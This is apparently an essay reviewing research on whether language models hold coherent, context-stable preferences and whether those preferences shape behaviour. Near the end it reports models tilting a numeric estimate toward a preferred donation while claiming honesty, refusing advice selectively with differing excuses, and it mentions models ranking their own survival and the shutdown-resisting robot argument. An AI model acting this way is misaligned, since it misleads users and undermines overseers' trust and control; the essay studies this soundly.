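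Another experiment used 20 short scenarios to test whether language models value some outcomes as means to others. In one, Bob can work hard for a promotion, with a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't work for it, the chances are 20% and 80%. If the promotion has a utility of 1 and burning out has a utility of −1, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working for it 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. They matched it much less well when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. Mazeika and colleagues infer that language models value some things for what they lead to, but a model that simply approved of hard work would produce the same result.

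### Looking for utilities inside the network

A good fit supports only the claim that a language model chooses as if it had a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to test whether anything inside the network corresponds to the fitted utilities. When a language model reads a sentence, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose weights that made the total match the fitted utilities for some outcomes, then checked whether the same weights predicted the utilities of others.

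They could do this only with language models whose developers had published the weights, which excludes GPT-4o. In the smallest, Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it was almost as accurate as the fitted utility function.

But a probe can predict a language model's choices without detecting anything like a preference. If the model usually prefers mathematics problems to other tasks, a probe can do this just by detecting mathematics. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) sets three tests for a genuine evaluation. The probe should predict preferences across different tasks and contexts, its reading should change when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and altering the activations it reads should change the model's choices.

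*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports experiments of this kind on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The researchers showed Gemma two tasks and let it choose which to complete, rather than asking about imaginary outcomes. They trained a probe on eleven topics and tested it on a twelfth, repeating this for each topic. The probe's readings correlated with Gemma's fitted utilities at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. A probe that used only a small program's summary of each task's text reached 0.35, so the topic and wording of a task explain some of the result, but probably not most.

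The probe's readings also changed when Gemma's preferences did. An instruction such as "You hate cheese" made Gemma avoid tasks about cheese and lowered the probe's readings for those tasks, which is what we would expect from an evaluation. Such instructions can easily change the ranking, since the utilities fitted under them had a correlation of only 0.11 with the original ones.

The evidence that these activations cause Gemma's choices is weaker. The researchers strengthened the pattern the probe detects while Gemma read one task and weakened it while Gemma read the other. Among pairs where Gemma had no firm favourite, this changed the chance of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, while changes in random directions had almost no effect. A programmer can control the flower-delivery program much more strongly by changing its stored utilities, so other parts of the network probably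 also influence Gemma's choices, or the probe captures only part of its evaluation.

### From a good fit to values

Mazeika and colleagues draw much broader conclusions. They report that "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization", in contrast to the view that AI preferences are random and meaningless, and add that AIs are acquiring their own goals and values.

A third possibility is that GPT-4o ranks outcomes consistently when asked to compare them, but the ranking has little influence on how it writes an essay or fixes a program. A claim about its outputs in general needs evidence from tasks where nobody asks for a comparison. High held-out accuracy on forced choices is not such evidence, though Mazeika and colleagues also tested answers to open-ended questions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act before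 crediting a language model with desires. The probes provide evidence about internal representations, but the forced choices are evidence only of a disposition to answer questions in a certain way.

Three further objections concern the fit itself.

### Do such fits come too cheaply?

Some utility function fits any behaviour, so a sceptic may say that finding one is uninformative. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from a case where the sceptic is almost right. A language model gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that could come next, and we can always rewrite those probabilities as utilities. An observer who wants to treat the utilities as stable preferences has to check that they meet further restrictions. For example, an option should have the same utility whichever letter labels it, and adding a third option should not change how the first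 two compare.

Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply to the simple version of the objection. They fixed the list of outcomes before fitting the utility function, then tested whether it predicted choices between new pairs of those outcomes. The random program shows how this test turns out for an agent with no ranking.

A stronger version of the objection is that a utility function can also fit choices based only on wording. If a program counted the cheerful words in each description and picked the description with more of them, a utility function would predict its choices almost perfectly, even though the program would have no goals beyond sorting sentences. Comparing GPT-4o with random answers doesn't rule out that GPT-4o chooses in a similar way, because the program's answers aren't random either.

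The Gemma experiments count against the simplest explanation, that Gemma was only reacting to the surface of the text. If it were, the text-only probe should have done much better, and telling Gemma that it hates cheese should not have changed how the network represented the same task internally. But the text-only probe relied on a small program that may have missed much of the text's meaning. A language model could also have learned in detail which outcomes people consider good, and apply that knowledge whenever someone asks. Its judgements would then be consistent, but we would still need to find out whether it acts on them.

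### Does the spread hide inconsistency?

Thurstone's formula treats variation in an agent's answers as noise around a single mean, but some of the variation might come from a second ranking. Suppose a language model ranks $500,000 first, $10 second and the discovery of a new species third in 70% of its answers. In the other 30%, it ranks the new species first, $500,000 second and $10 third. It therefore always prefers $500,000 to $10, and prefers each sum of money to the new species 70% of the time.

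A Thurstonian fit can match these three rates almost exactly by giving the two sums of money very narrow spreads and the new species a slightly lower mean and a wide spread. An observer would conclude that the language model has one ranking and is unsure about the new species, when it has two definite rankings. The observer would not find the mistake by checking held-out accuracy, because the majority answer to every question follows the more common ranking.

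This matters to anyone who suspects that an agent's preferences depend on context, but it does not explain the 92.0% accuracy. The formula always gives the higher probability to the outcome with the higher mean, whatever the spreads, so adjusting the spreads can't turn a wrong prediction into a right one. The computer could adjust them in the same way for the random program, where accuracy was still 50.3%.

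GPT-4o's decisiveness also limits how many of its answers a second ranking could have produced. On average, only about 10% of its answers differed from its own majority answer. A second ranking could have produced 30% of the answers only if it agreed with the main one on about two-thirds of pairs. This limit applies only to the way the researchers asked these questions, since a different task might bring out a second ranking more often.

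The fit hides one kind of inconsistency more directly. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, so its choice changed with the order. Averaging over the two orders turns this into an even split, and GPT-4o counts as indifferent in the fit. The researchers think GPT-4o was expressing indifference in the only way the question allowed. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Across many language models, the fits were also much more accurate when the researchers averaged over both orders.

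The car example is persuasive because the order made a difference only when the two options were close in value. The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence, since removing any bias towards the letter A would make the ranking clearer, whether or not the bias expressed indifference. Averaging also discards information that would help predict GPT-4o's next answer. In the $3,000 case, its answer is entirely predictable from the order of the options, but the utility fit gives each option a 50% chance.

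### Did training build the structure in?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on giving AI human values and found that 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, in their technical methods. They ask whether anyone should be surprised that language models behave as a theory of rational choice predicts if developers train them according to that theory.

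A common training method shows what they have in mind. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a separate network to give each answer a score. A standard formula for this is

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two answers. If *r*₁ is 2 higher than *r*₂, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first answer about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The formula is almost the same shape as Thurstone's, so developers put answers on a single scale before anyone tries to recover a scale from the language model's choices.

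An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues supports the objection. They had Llama 3.3 play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded how the simulated citizens voted on about 10,000 questions. They then trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on the results. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Ordinary training can therefore give a language model a particular pattern of preferences that extends to questions it has not seen. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a similar result for beliefs. Language models apply Bayes' rule badly, but do much better after training on the predictions of a program that follows it.

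One reply is that the source of a preference doesn't determine whether an agent has it, since people acquire many of their values from parents and teachers. In addition, training scores a model's answers, not outcomes in the world. Developers probably did not set out to teach GPT-4o that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones, so even if training encouraged the model to rank things consistently, it did not directly specify this ranking.

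The probes provide some evidence about when the information that predicts preferences appears in training. A probe trained on the activations of an earlier version of Gemma, which had learned only to predict text, still predicted the finished version's preferences on unfamiliar topics. Its correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the finished version. The gap was largest for harmful requests, mathematics, coding and other areas that developers concentrate on in later training. Much of the information therefore existed before Gemma was trained on preferences. At that stage it may only have described the tasks, and later training may have turned it into something that influences choices.

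A more direct test would compare how consistently the same language model chooses before and after preference training. The main experiments of Mazeika and colleagues used finished chat systems, so they can't provide that comparison. Without it, the high accuracy of these fits only weakly supports Omohundro's argument that capable agents will make themselves coherent to avoid losses. Developers may have trained the coherence in, and no language model in the experiments lost anything by choosing incoherently.

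## Whether one fitted function holds across contexts and rewordings

The utility fit for GPT-4o predicted new choices well, but those choices were answers to the same short question used to produce the fit. Testing with only one question can't show where the fit stops working. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the question in small ways. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the preferences Mazeika's team found held when the question was translated into seven languages, when its phrasing and option labels were changed, and when unrelated text was added.

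Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found similar stability in nine language models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Rewording the question made less difference than switching models. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, also had little effect.

Changing the scenario can affect a model's choices more than changing the wording. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines how 30 language models chose between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models chose the long-term option over 20 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, while others barely changed.

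### The same choice in five kinds of writing

Trhlik and colleagues varied the task in which the language model chose between outcomes. Besides the neutral question and the Reddit post, they used a news article, a school essay and a vlog script. They named the kind of writing in a line before the two outcomes, and in a line after them told the language model to do the task and state its choice. In each context, they asked about all 1,225 pairs of the fifty outcomes, with the same 20 repeats and reversals as Mazeika and colleagues, and fitted a separate Thurstonian model.

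The average correlation between the rankings from two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Averaged over the five language models, 60.8% of outcomes still changed rank between at least two contexts by more than chance would explain. The average move between two contexts was 2.5 places out of fifty.

Both results can be true because a correlation over very different outcomes changes little when similar ones are reordered. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes concern human life, namely preventing one death or adding one healthy year of life in each of seven world regions. If these fourteen were next to each other in the ranking, and a change of context exactly reversed their order while the other 36 stayed in place, the two rankings would still have a correlation of 0.956.

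World events moved least, by an average of 1.4 places, compared with 2.9 for outcomes about human life and 3.1 for those about animals. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom in every context. How Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked a human life against a limit on AI varied with the task. When it wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing one death below keeping an AI system from copying and modifying itself for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

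Some of the figures for single topics look more dramatic than they are. Mistral Small 4 ranked four outcomes about its own survival, and the rankings from its two least similar contexts had a correlation of only 0.40. With four outcomes, moving one of them by two places is enough to produce that figure.

### Ratios that depend on the zero point

Trhlik and colleagues also compared the sizes of the utilities. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median result was 2.47. They call the ratios exchange rates and conclude that a language model has a family of them, one for each context.

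Such ratios need a fixed zero. The researchers used "no change" as the zero in every context, so the ratios depend on how highly the language model values "no change". Suppose A has a utility of 5, B has 3 and "no change" has 1. Measured from "no change", A is worth 4 and B is worth 2, so the ratio is 2. If "no change" falls to 0 in a Reddit post and the other utilities stay the same, A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, so the ratio drops to about 1.7, even though the language model still chooses between A and B exactly as before. Something like this may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which ranked "no change" much lower in Reddit posts.

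Ratios also swing widely when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero. If A is worth 2 and B falls from 1.1 to 1.0, the ratio rises from 1.8 to 2. If B falls by the same amount from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20. Receiving one dollar and owing one dollar are both very close to "no change", so pairs that include them should show large swings. This probably explains some of the most extreme results. In a tenth of all pairs, the largest ratio was at least 22 times the smallest, averaged over the language models.

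The median is less affected by such cases, but some instability remains when the denominator is a large sum. The utility of saving a life, or of adding a year to one, divided by the utility of receiving $1 million typically varied 1.84-fold. That figure compares the largest of five ratios with the smallest, so it is higher than the change between two typical contexts, which was about 1.55-fold. Part of even that smaller change may be sampling error. Trhlik and colleagues checked the effects of rewording and temperature on a different task, so their checks do not show how much the ratios would vary within a single context.

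A ratio of utilities is also different from the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues, which give the amounts of two goods that are equally good. If preventing a death has twice the utility of receiving $1 million, it is worth $2 million only if the second million adds as much utility as the first. On the logarithmic curves they fitted, the second million would add much less, so preventing the death could be worth far more than $2 million. We therefore can't use the 2.47 to work out how much the reported rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would change in a news article.

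### The neutral question is a context too

Trhlik and colleagues tested rewording with rankings of fifteen countries on qualities such as vibes, the beauty of their people and life expectancy, in the same five contexts. For Llama 3.3, changing the context altered the ranking significantly in 22 of 60 tests (37%), rewording the instructions in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). At the threshold they used, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, so temperature had no clear effect and rewording had at most a small one.

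A utility function fitted to answers to a neutral question describes one context, which may not be typical. The results give no support to the idea that the neutral question reveals a language model's real preferences and that tasks then distort them. All five language models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than their average under the neutral question, and less than their average in vlog scripts. Their reasoning under the neutral question was formal and used words such as "perhaps" unusually often. In the experiment with fifty outcomes, only the Reddit rankings differed more from those of the other contexts than the neutral rankings did.

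Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may have changed only a language model's guesses about what the user expects, but add that their conclusion about context holds either way. That is true if the aim is only to predict what a language model will argue in a Reddit post. Predicting how it will act when it can delete files or send payments requires knowing whether its preferences changed too, because a real change in preferences might affect those actions even if a guess about what Reddit readers enjoy did not.

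Another possibility is that the choice in the vlog script belongs to an imagined speaker, since the user is supposed to read the script aloud in the first person. The language model's own values may be unchanged, just as a novelist's are when she writes a speech for a villain.

### Seven steps from worse to better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the question the same and varied the outcomes. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep slump to a barely noticeable one. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, and people checked them. The researchers then discarded ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could not reliably recover, which left 100.

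In one test, language models chose between two steps of the same ladder and picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers used only ladders whose order GPT-5.5 had already agreed with, which partly explains the figure.

In the main test, language models compared each of the ladder's seven steps with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder. For each outside outcome, a seven-point curve shows how often the model chose each step over it. If each step is better than the last, the curve should never dip. Averaged over 16 set-ups, only 59.5% of the curves never dipped. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Without that version of GLM-4.5, the average is 62.8%.

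A dip can appear by chance even when nothing is wrong with the preferences, because the researchers asked each question only 20 times. Suppose two neighbouring steps are equally attractive, and the language model chooses each over the outside outcome with a probability of 50%. If its answers are random samples, the two steps will tie about one time in eight, and the higher step will appear worse 44% of the time. If the model chooses each step with a probability of 90%, the higher step will still appear worse 39% of the time. A curve with several such pairs would usually fail.

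Ajayi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a language model always output the most probable next word. The ten repeats of a question in the same order should then give nearly the same answer. The researchers report that choice rates were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the 44% greatly overstates the noise in their experiment. Some noise may remain, because commercial services do not always give identical answers at temperature 0. If a model reasons before it answers, a small difference early in its reasoning can also change its answer.

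But temperature 0 also exaggerates small differences. Suppose a language model would choose step 4 over an outside outcome with 51% probability, and step 5 over the same outcome with 49% probability. The two steps are practically equal, but at temperature 0 the model always chooses step 4 over the outside outcome and never chooses step 5 over it, which is the largest dip possible. Repeating the questions doesn't show how close the choices were, because the answers stay the same.

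Ajayi and colleagues accept that language models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps. The 97.3% result shows that the models usually can when both steps are presented together. A difference that is obvious in a direct comparison may still have little influence when the model compares each step with a new tax law.

The size of a dip also matters. If a step wins in both orders of the options and the next step wins in only one, the choice rate falls from 1 to 0.5, which could mean that the language model is close to indifferent. If the rate falls from 1 at step 4 to 0 at step 5, the language model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the outside outcome, and the outside outcome to step 5. No single ranking can fit this cycle, which is like the car buyer's. The test counts both dips as failures.

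The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a language model prefers a cure for cancer to every step of a ladder about its own savings, its choices are coherent, but they don't show whether it responds to the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with reasoning switched on, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant rise, so at least 22% passed the test without a significant rise.

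Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether a step's position on its ladder helps to predict choices that they had not used in the fitting. It did for about 95% of ladders. It helped on 92% of ladders even for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, although only 25.3% of that model's curves never dipped. The order of the steps therefore helps to predict a language model's choices, though it often fails for neighbouring steps.

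Dips were most common on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce the disagreements about these subjects in their training text. But the experiment included only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so the result could also be due to quirks of those four ladders.

### Prices that do not add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much money options were worth to a user, instead of asking for choices. The answers therefore concern the user's preferences, not the language model's own. Some software uses such judgements to make decisions for people. A user describes what she wants, a language model estimates what the options are worth to her, and the software picks the best one.

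In the experiment, each language model read a short description of a user, such as a traveller who cares mainly about low fares. It then answered two kinds of question. One asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The other presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

If an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, a language model's value estimates should agree with its direct comparisons. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B. A costs $350 and B costs $220, so she would gain $50 from A and $80 from B, and B's price could rise by $30 before she became indifferent. If the model instead answers that B would have to be $20 cheaper for her to be indifferent, no single set of dollar values fits all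 its answers. Software would book B if it relied on the stated values and A if it relied on the direct comparison.

Ford and colleagues tested six language models on flight, apartment and hotel purchases, with three user descriptions for each, and repeated every question 15 times. They then looked for the dollar values that best fit all the answers about each user. The typical remaining error was about 2% to 6% of the prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. For five of the models, the errors were too large for random variation to explain in all nine cases. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6, this was true in four.

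The errors were larger for hotels partly because of the design. There were only three hotel rooms, so the fit had three adjustable values for 23 average answers. The fit for flights had much more freedom, with 19 values for 38 answers. The hotel offers also included a half-star room for $1,000 a night, for which a point of indifference is hard to identify.

Depending on the language model, 42% to 88% of direct comparisons differed from the stated values by more than sampling error. Only 2% to 12.5% clearly favoured a different offer. The two kinds of question therefore usually gave the same answer about which offer was better, but often gave different answers about how much better it was. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that rankings were much more stable than ratios.

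Some of the disagreement may not be a mistake. Subtracting the price from the value assumes that a dollar always matters equally to the user, which is false for someone near the limit of her budget. One of the apartment descriptions mentions staying within a reasonable budget. People also give different values when researchers ask in different ways. Ford and colleagues tested no people, so the experiment can't show that language models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

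The study is at most indirect evidence about language models' own preferences. A language model could have firm preferences and still be bad at guessing what a stranger would pay. The descriptions are also vague, for instance saying that a user would pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight without giving an amount. But the results suggest that exchange rates inferred from one kind of question may differ from those inferred from another.

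### How an accurate fit can miss the changes

These results and the 92.0% accuracy of the fit for GPT-4o can both be right, because a high overall accuracy can include much lower accuracy on hard pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of pairs are easy, like a kayak and an asteroid impact, and a utility function predicts 98% of them correctly. The other 20% are hard, and it predicts 70% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4%.

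If a change of context made the function no better than a coin toss at predicting the hard pairs, its overall accuracy would fall only to 88.4%. If a change of context reversed the order of the fourteen outcomes about human life, it would change the answers to 91 of the 1,225 pairs. A ranking from the old context would still predict 92.6% of choices in the new one, but it would be wrong about every choice between two of those fourteen outcomes.

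A language model may have no settled preference between the options in many hard pairs. The experiments of Mazeika and colleagues and of Trhlik and colleagues did not offer that answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 language models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended. When the researchers asked about preferences in the abstract, the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. If a model without a settled preference has to choose anyway, a slight influence from the context may determine its choice.

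An answer of "it depends" could mean indifference or a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If it is a gap, there may be no exact exchange rate, and we should expect a different rate in each context. But developers also train language models to be cautious about moral questions, so some of these answers may reflect this caution more than the lack of a preference.

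### One function, five functions or a shared core

An observer of the five writing tasks could describe a language model by one utility function, or by context-indexed preferences with five separate functions. She could also use a shared core with local adjustments:

*u*(*o*, *c*) = *u*(*o*) + *a*(*o*, *c*)

Here *u*(*o*) is the utility that outcome *o* has in every context, and *a*(*o*, *c*) is an adjustment for context *c*. Most of the adjustments are zero. If none were, the formula would just be a longer way of writing five separate functions.

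Once the zero and unit are chosen arbitrarily, one shared function for fifty outcomes requires 48 numbers, and five separate functions require 240. How many the third description requires depends on how many adjustments it needs. For example, Claude's answers in Reddit posts were unusually favourable to debt and to a housing crash. If one number can raise the utility of all the debts and another can raise the utility of the crash, the shared function and these two adjustments require only 50 numbers.

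Each of the five functions should predict best in the context where the observer fitted it, but the gain may look small. Suppose a shared function predicts 60% of the hard pairs in the earlier example, and a separate function for each context predicts 70%. Overall accuracy then rises from 90.4% to 92.4%, but the observer needs 192 extra numbers. The gain isn't worth the added complexity if she cares about all pairs equally, but it may be if the hard pairs are choices between lives.

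Trhlik and colleagues did not report how well a function fitted in one context predicts choices in another, which would be the most direct test, but other researchers could run it on their published data. Their results weakly suggest a shared core. The five contexts form ten pairs, and an outcome whose rank shifts in only one context will differ in four of those pairs. The outcomes that changed rank significantly did so in 3.6 pairs on average, which is roughly what we would see if most of them shifted in one context and kept about the same rank in the other four. We might also see this average if the experiment missed many smaller changes.

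*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports a different alternative to the single function, in which a language model's answers come from several complete rankings. The model that followed one ranking in 70% of its answers and another in the rest was an example. Such a description can fit the overall choice rates well, but because the rankings are hidden, the observer also needs some way to tell which one will determine the next answer.

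Unlike the five separate functions, the shared function can predict choices in a new context, such as a legal brief. Given the average correlation of 0.96, its predictions about very different outcomes will probably be good. The core makes the same predictions until the observer finds a rule for the adjustments, and the evidence is against a rule based on formality. The language models wrote most formally in school essays and least formally in vlog scripts, yet the rankings from these two contexts were the most similar, with an average difference of 1.9 places. The rankings from the neutral question and the Reddit post differed most, by an average of 3.5 places.

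A shared core with a few adjustments therefore seems the best description for general use. It is only slightly more complex than a single function and can include the exceptions researchers have found. A hospital still couldn't use it to predict how a language model will rank patients when drafting a policy, because the core is least reliable when lives are closely matched and nobody has measured the adjustment for that task. The hospital would have to test the model itself.

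## Whether fitted preferences guide other behaviour

A language model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked does not necessarily act on that ranking.

An expected-utility maximiser must act on its utilities as well as rank outcomes. Suppose one is writing an essay for a competition, and extra care would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. If winning gives it 10 more units of utility than losing, extra care adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected utility. If winning gives it only 1 more unit, extra care adds 0.2. If the effort itself lowers its utility by 0.5, it should take extra care for the first prize but not the second. If the effort doesn't lower its utility, it should do its best for both. Either way, its utilities determine how hard it works, even though nobody has asked it to compare anything. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because its utilities guide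 its actions in this way. If they affected only its answers to questions, his argument would give no reason to fear it.

### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used the seven models whose choices they had already fitted with 94.4% held-out accuracy, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese into English.

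Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third, within the same subject. For Kimi K2.5, for example, the higher-ranked outcome could be saving sixty people from Eswatini and the lower-ranked one saving one person from North Korea. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and subject, or 8,400 in total.

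Three other language models judged which entry in each pair was better, without seeing the prizes. They read each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. The researchers then used the same procedure to compare other kinds of prompt.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
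| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked prizes made no clear difference for any model on any task. The percentages leave out ties, and the judges reached a verdict on only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs. If we count each tie as half a win, the result is even closer to 50%.

Both prompts in this comparison offered the same prize, funding for treatment at a children's hospital, but one added an appeal for effort, which told the model that the task was extremely important and that it should take the greatest possible care. The appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The first result therefore cannot be explained by the models being unable to write better or the judges being unable to recognise better writing. The appeal made essays about 17 words longer on average,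 with rarer words and more in-depth arguments, while offering a high-ranked prize instead of a low-ranked one made them 0.3 words longer.

### Believing in the prize

A commenter on *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's post about the experiment, suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. If so, they would have had no reason to work for the prizes. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the quality of the work. He added that when the models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value.

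The harmful prizes are weaker evidence of belief than this suggests. One prize was research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Developers train language models not to help with such research, and this training could make a model write less, or worse, whenever a prompt mentions it, whether or not the model believes a sponsor exists. The models' reasoning is better evidence, although other language models assessed it and the main experiment did not let the models reason. When the researchers repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on, the prizes still made no difference.

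### Doing one's best by default

Another commenter asked whether training had already pushed the models' work to its limit. That seems to be true of standard tests in science, mathematics and programming, where an appeal for effort did not raise scores. On one programming test, models solved 57.7% of problems when offered a high-ranked prize, 59.5% when offered a low-ranked one and 57.3% when offered none. We can infer little about motivation from these results, since even the appeal had no effect.

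Entries written after the appeal easily beat the ordinary entries, so the models had room to improve. But entries written for high-ranked prizes won only 48.6% of comparisons with those same ordinary entries. This comparison matters because most of the low-ranked prizes were still good things, such as saving a single jellyfish. A maximiser with no reason to save effort would do its best for the jellyfish as well as for a thousand people, so a draw between high and low prizes would not count against it. However, it would also do its best for a prize without being told to, so its entries should have beaten the ordinary ones.

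A model might instead aim to give users what they ask for. Most people who request an essay want an ordinary one, while someone who demands the greatest possible care wants something more elaborate. On this reading, the model does its best to meet the request in both cases, and the appeal for care changes the request. This seems the most natural explanation of the results, but the fitted utilities would still be a poor guide to the model's work. An agent that maximised them would have taken into account that a better essay could save a thousand lives. A defender could add a large utility for doing what the user literally asked, but the result would differ from the function fitted to the model's choices.

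Dislike may carry over into other behaviour more than liking does. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gap between prizes, the entry for the higher-utility prize won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the political policies, where the low-ranked prizes included a national ban on abortion. The models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, rather than better for those they ranked high. But this is only one group out of ten, and across all the pairs a larger utility gap did not reliably lead to more wins.

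### Asking without listing the options

Mazeika and colleagues reported that utilities influence behaviour beyond forced choices. They asked language models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire, and checked how often the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share rose with the models' general ability and passed 60% for the largest.

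For the small version of Llama 3.1 that they retrained on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, the share fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after retraining. They say that the model's use of its utilities was mostly preserved. Whether that is right depends on how often a random answer would succeed, and they don't say in their description of the test how many options each question had. With four options, chance would be 25%, and retraining would have cut the model's advantage over chance by more than half, from 11.6 points to 5. With ten options, chance would be 10%, and the advantage would have fallen by about a quarter, from 26.6 points to 20.

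A high score would show only that the ranking survives a change of format, because the question about the fire still asks the model which painting it favours. A model that always named the most famous painting would score well without caring what happened to any of them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have similar utilities, so it would help to know how well one model's utilities predict another model's answers. If they predicted those answers almost as well as the second model's own utilities did, both models might just be repeating a common opinion.

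### Advice, refusals and test scores

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured preferences in one set of conversations and looked for the effects of those preferences in others. Five leading language models from two companies compared 72 possible recipients of donations. Rankings based on these comparisons agreed closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92) with those the models gave when asked to rank 36 of the recipients.

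The preferences predicted the models' donation advice very well. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' own preferences. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. However, asking which recipient deserves a donation is close to asking which is preferable. The prompt for pairs also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to consult their own preferences.

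Refusals are more revealing, because the model withholds an answer the user wanted. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. Three also gave different reasons depending on the recipient's rank. When they declined to advise on the recipients they ranked highest, they almost always said that giving was a personal decision, but for those they ranked lowest, they often said that they had to stay neutral. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model's preferences were involved. Controversy may explain some of this pattern, since a model may both rank a controversial recipient low and avoid discussing it, without either causing the other.

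Slama and colleagues then gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The largest effect was a rise in accuracy from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to only 89.5% for the most preferred. They found no effect on harder tasks that involved searching the web or breaking into practice computer systems, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. These results agree with those of Zhou and Ackerman, although the two teams used different tasks and models.

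### Tipping a choice

Preferences can also influence a model's answers when a user has asked for something else. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked language models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend: if the estimate was above a certain number, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Other conversations reversed the rule.

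The researchers set the threshold at the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should give an estimate on the favourable side about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58% of the time. Claude often revised its assumptions about giraffes until the total crossed the threshold, while repeating that it was giving an honest estimate.

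This shows that a consequence mentioned in a prompt can change a model's answer, but not that a fitted utility would predict the size of the change. The bias was as large, or nearly as large, when the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. A maximiser could behave like this if shifting an estimate hardly lowered its utility, since even a weak preference would then be enough. But the result is no evidence that the models gave more weight to a donation than to an embarrassing run.

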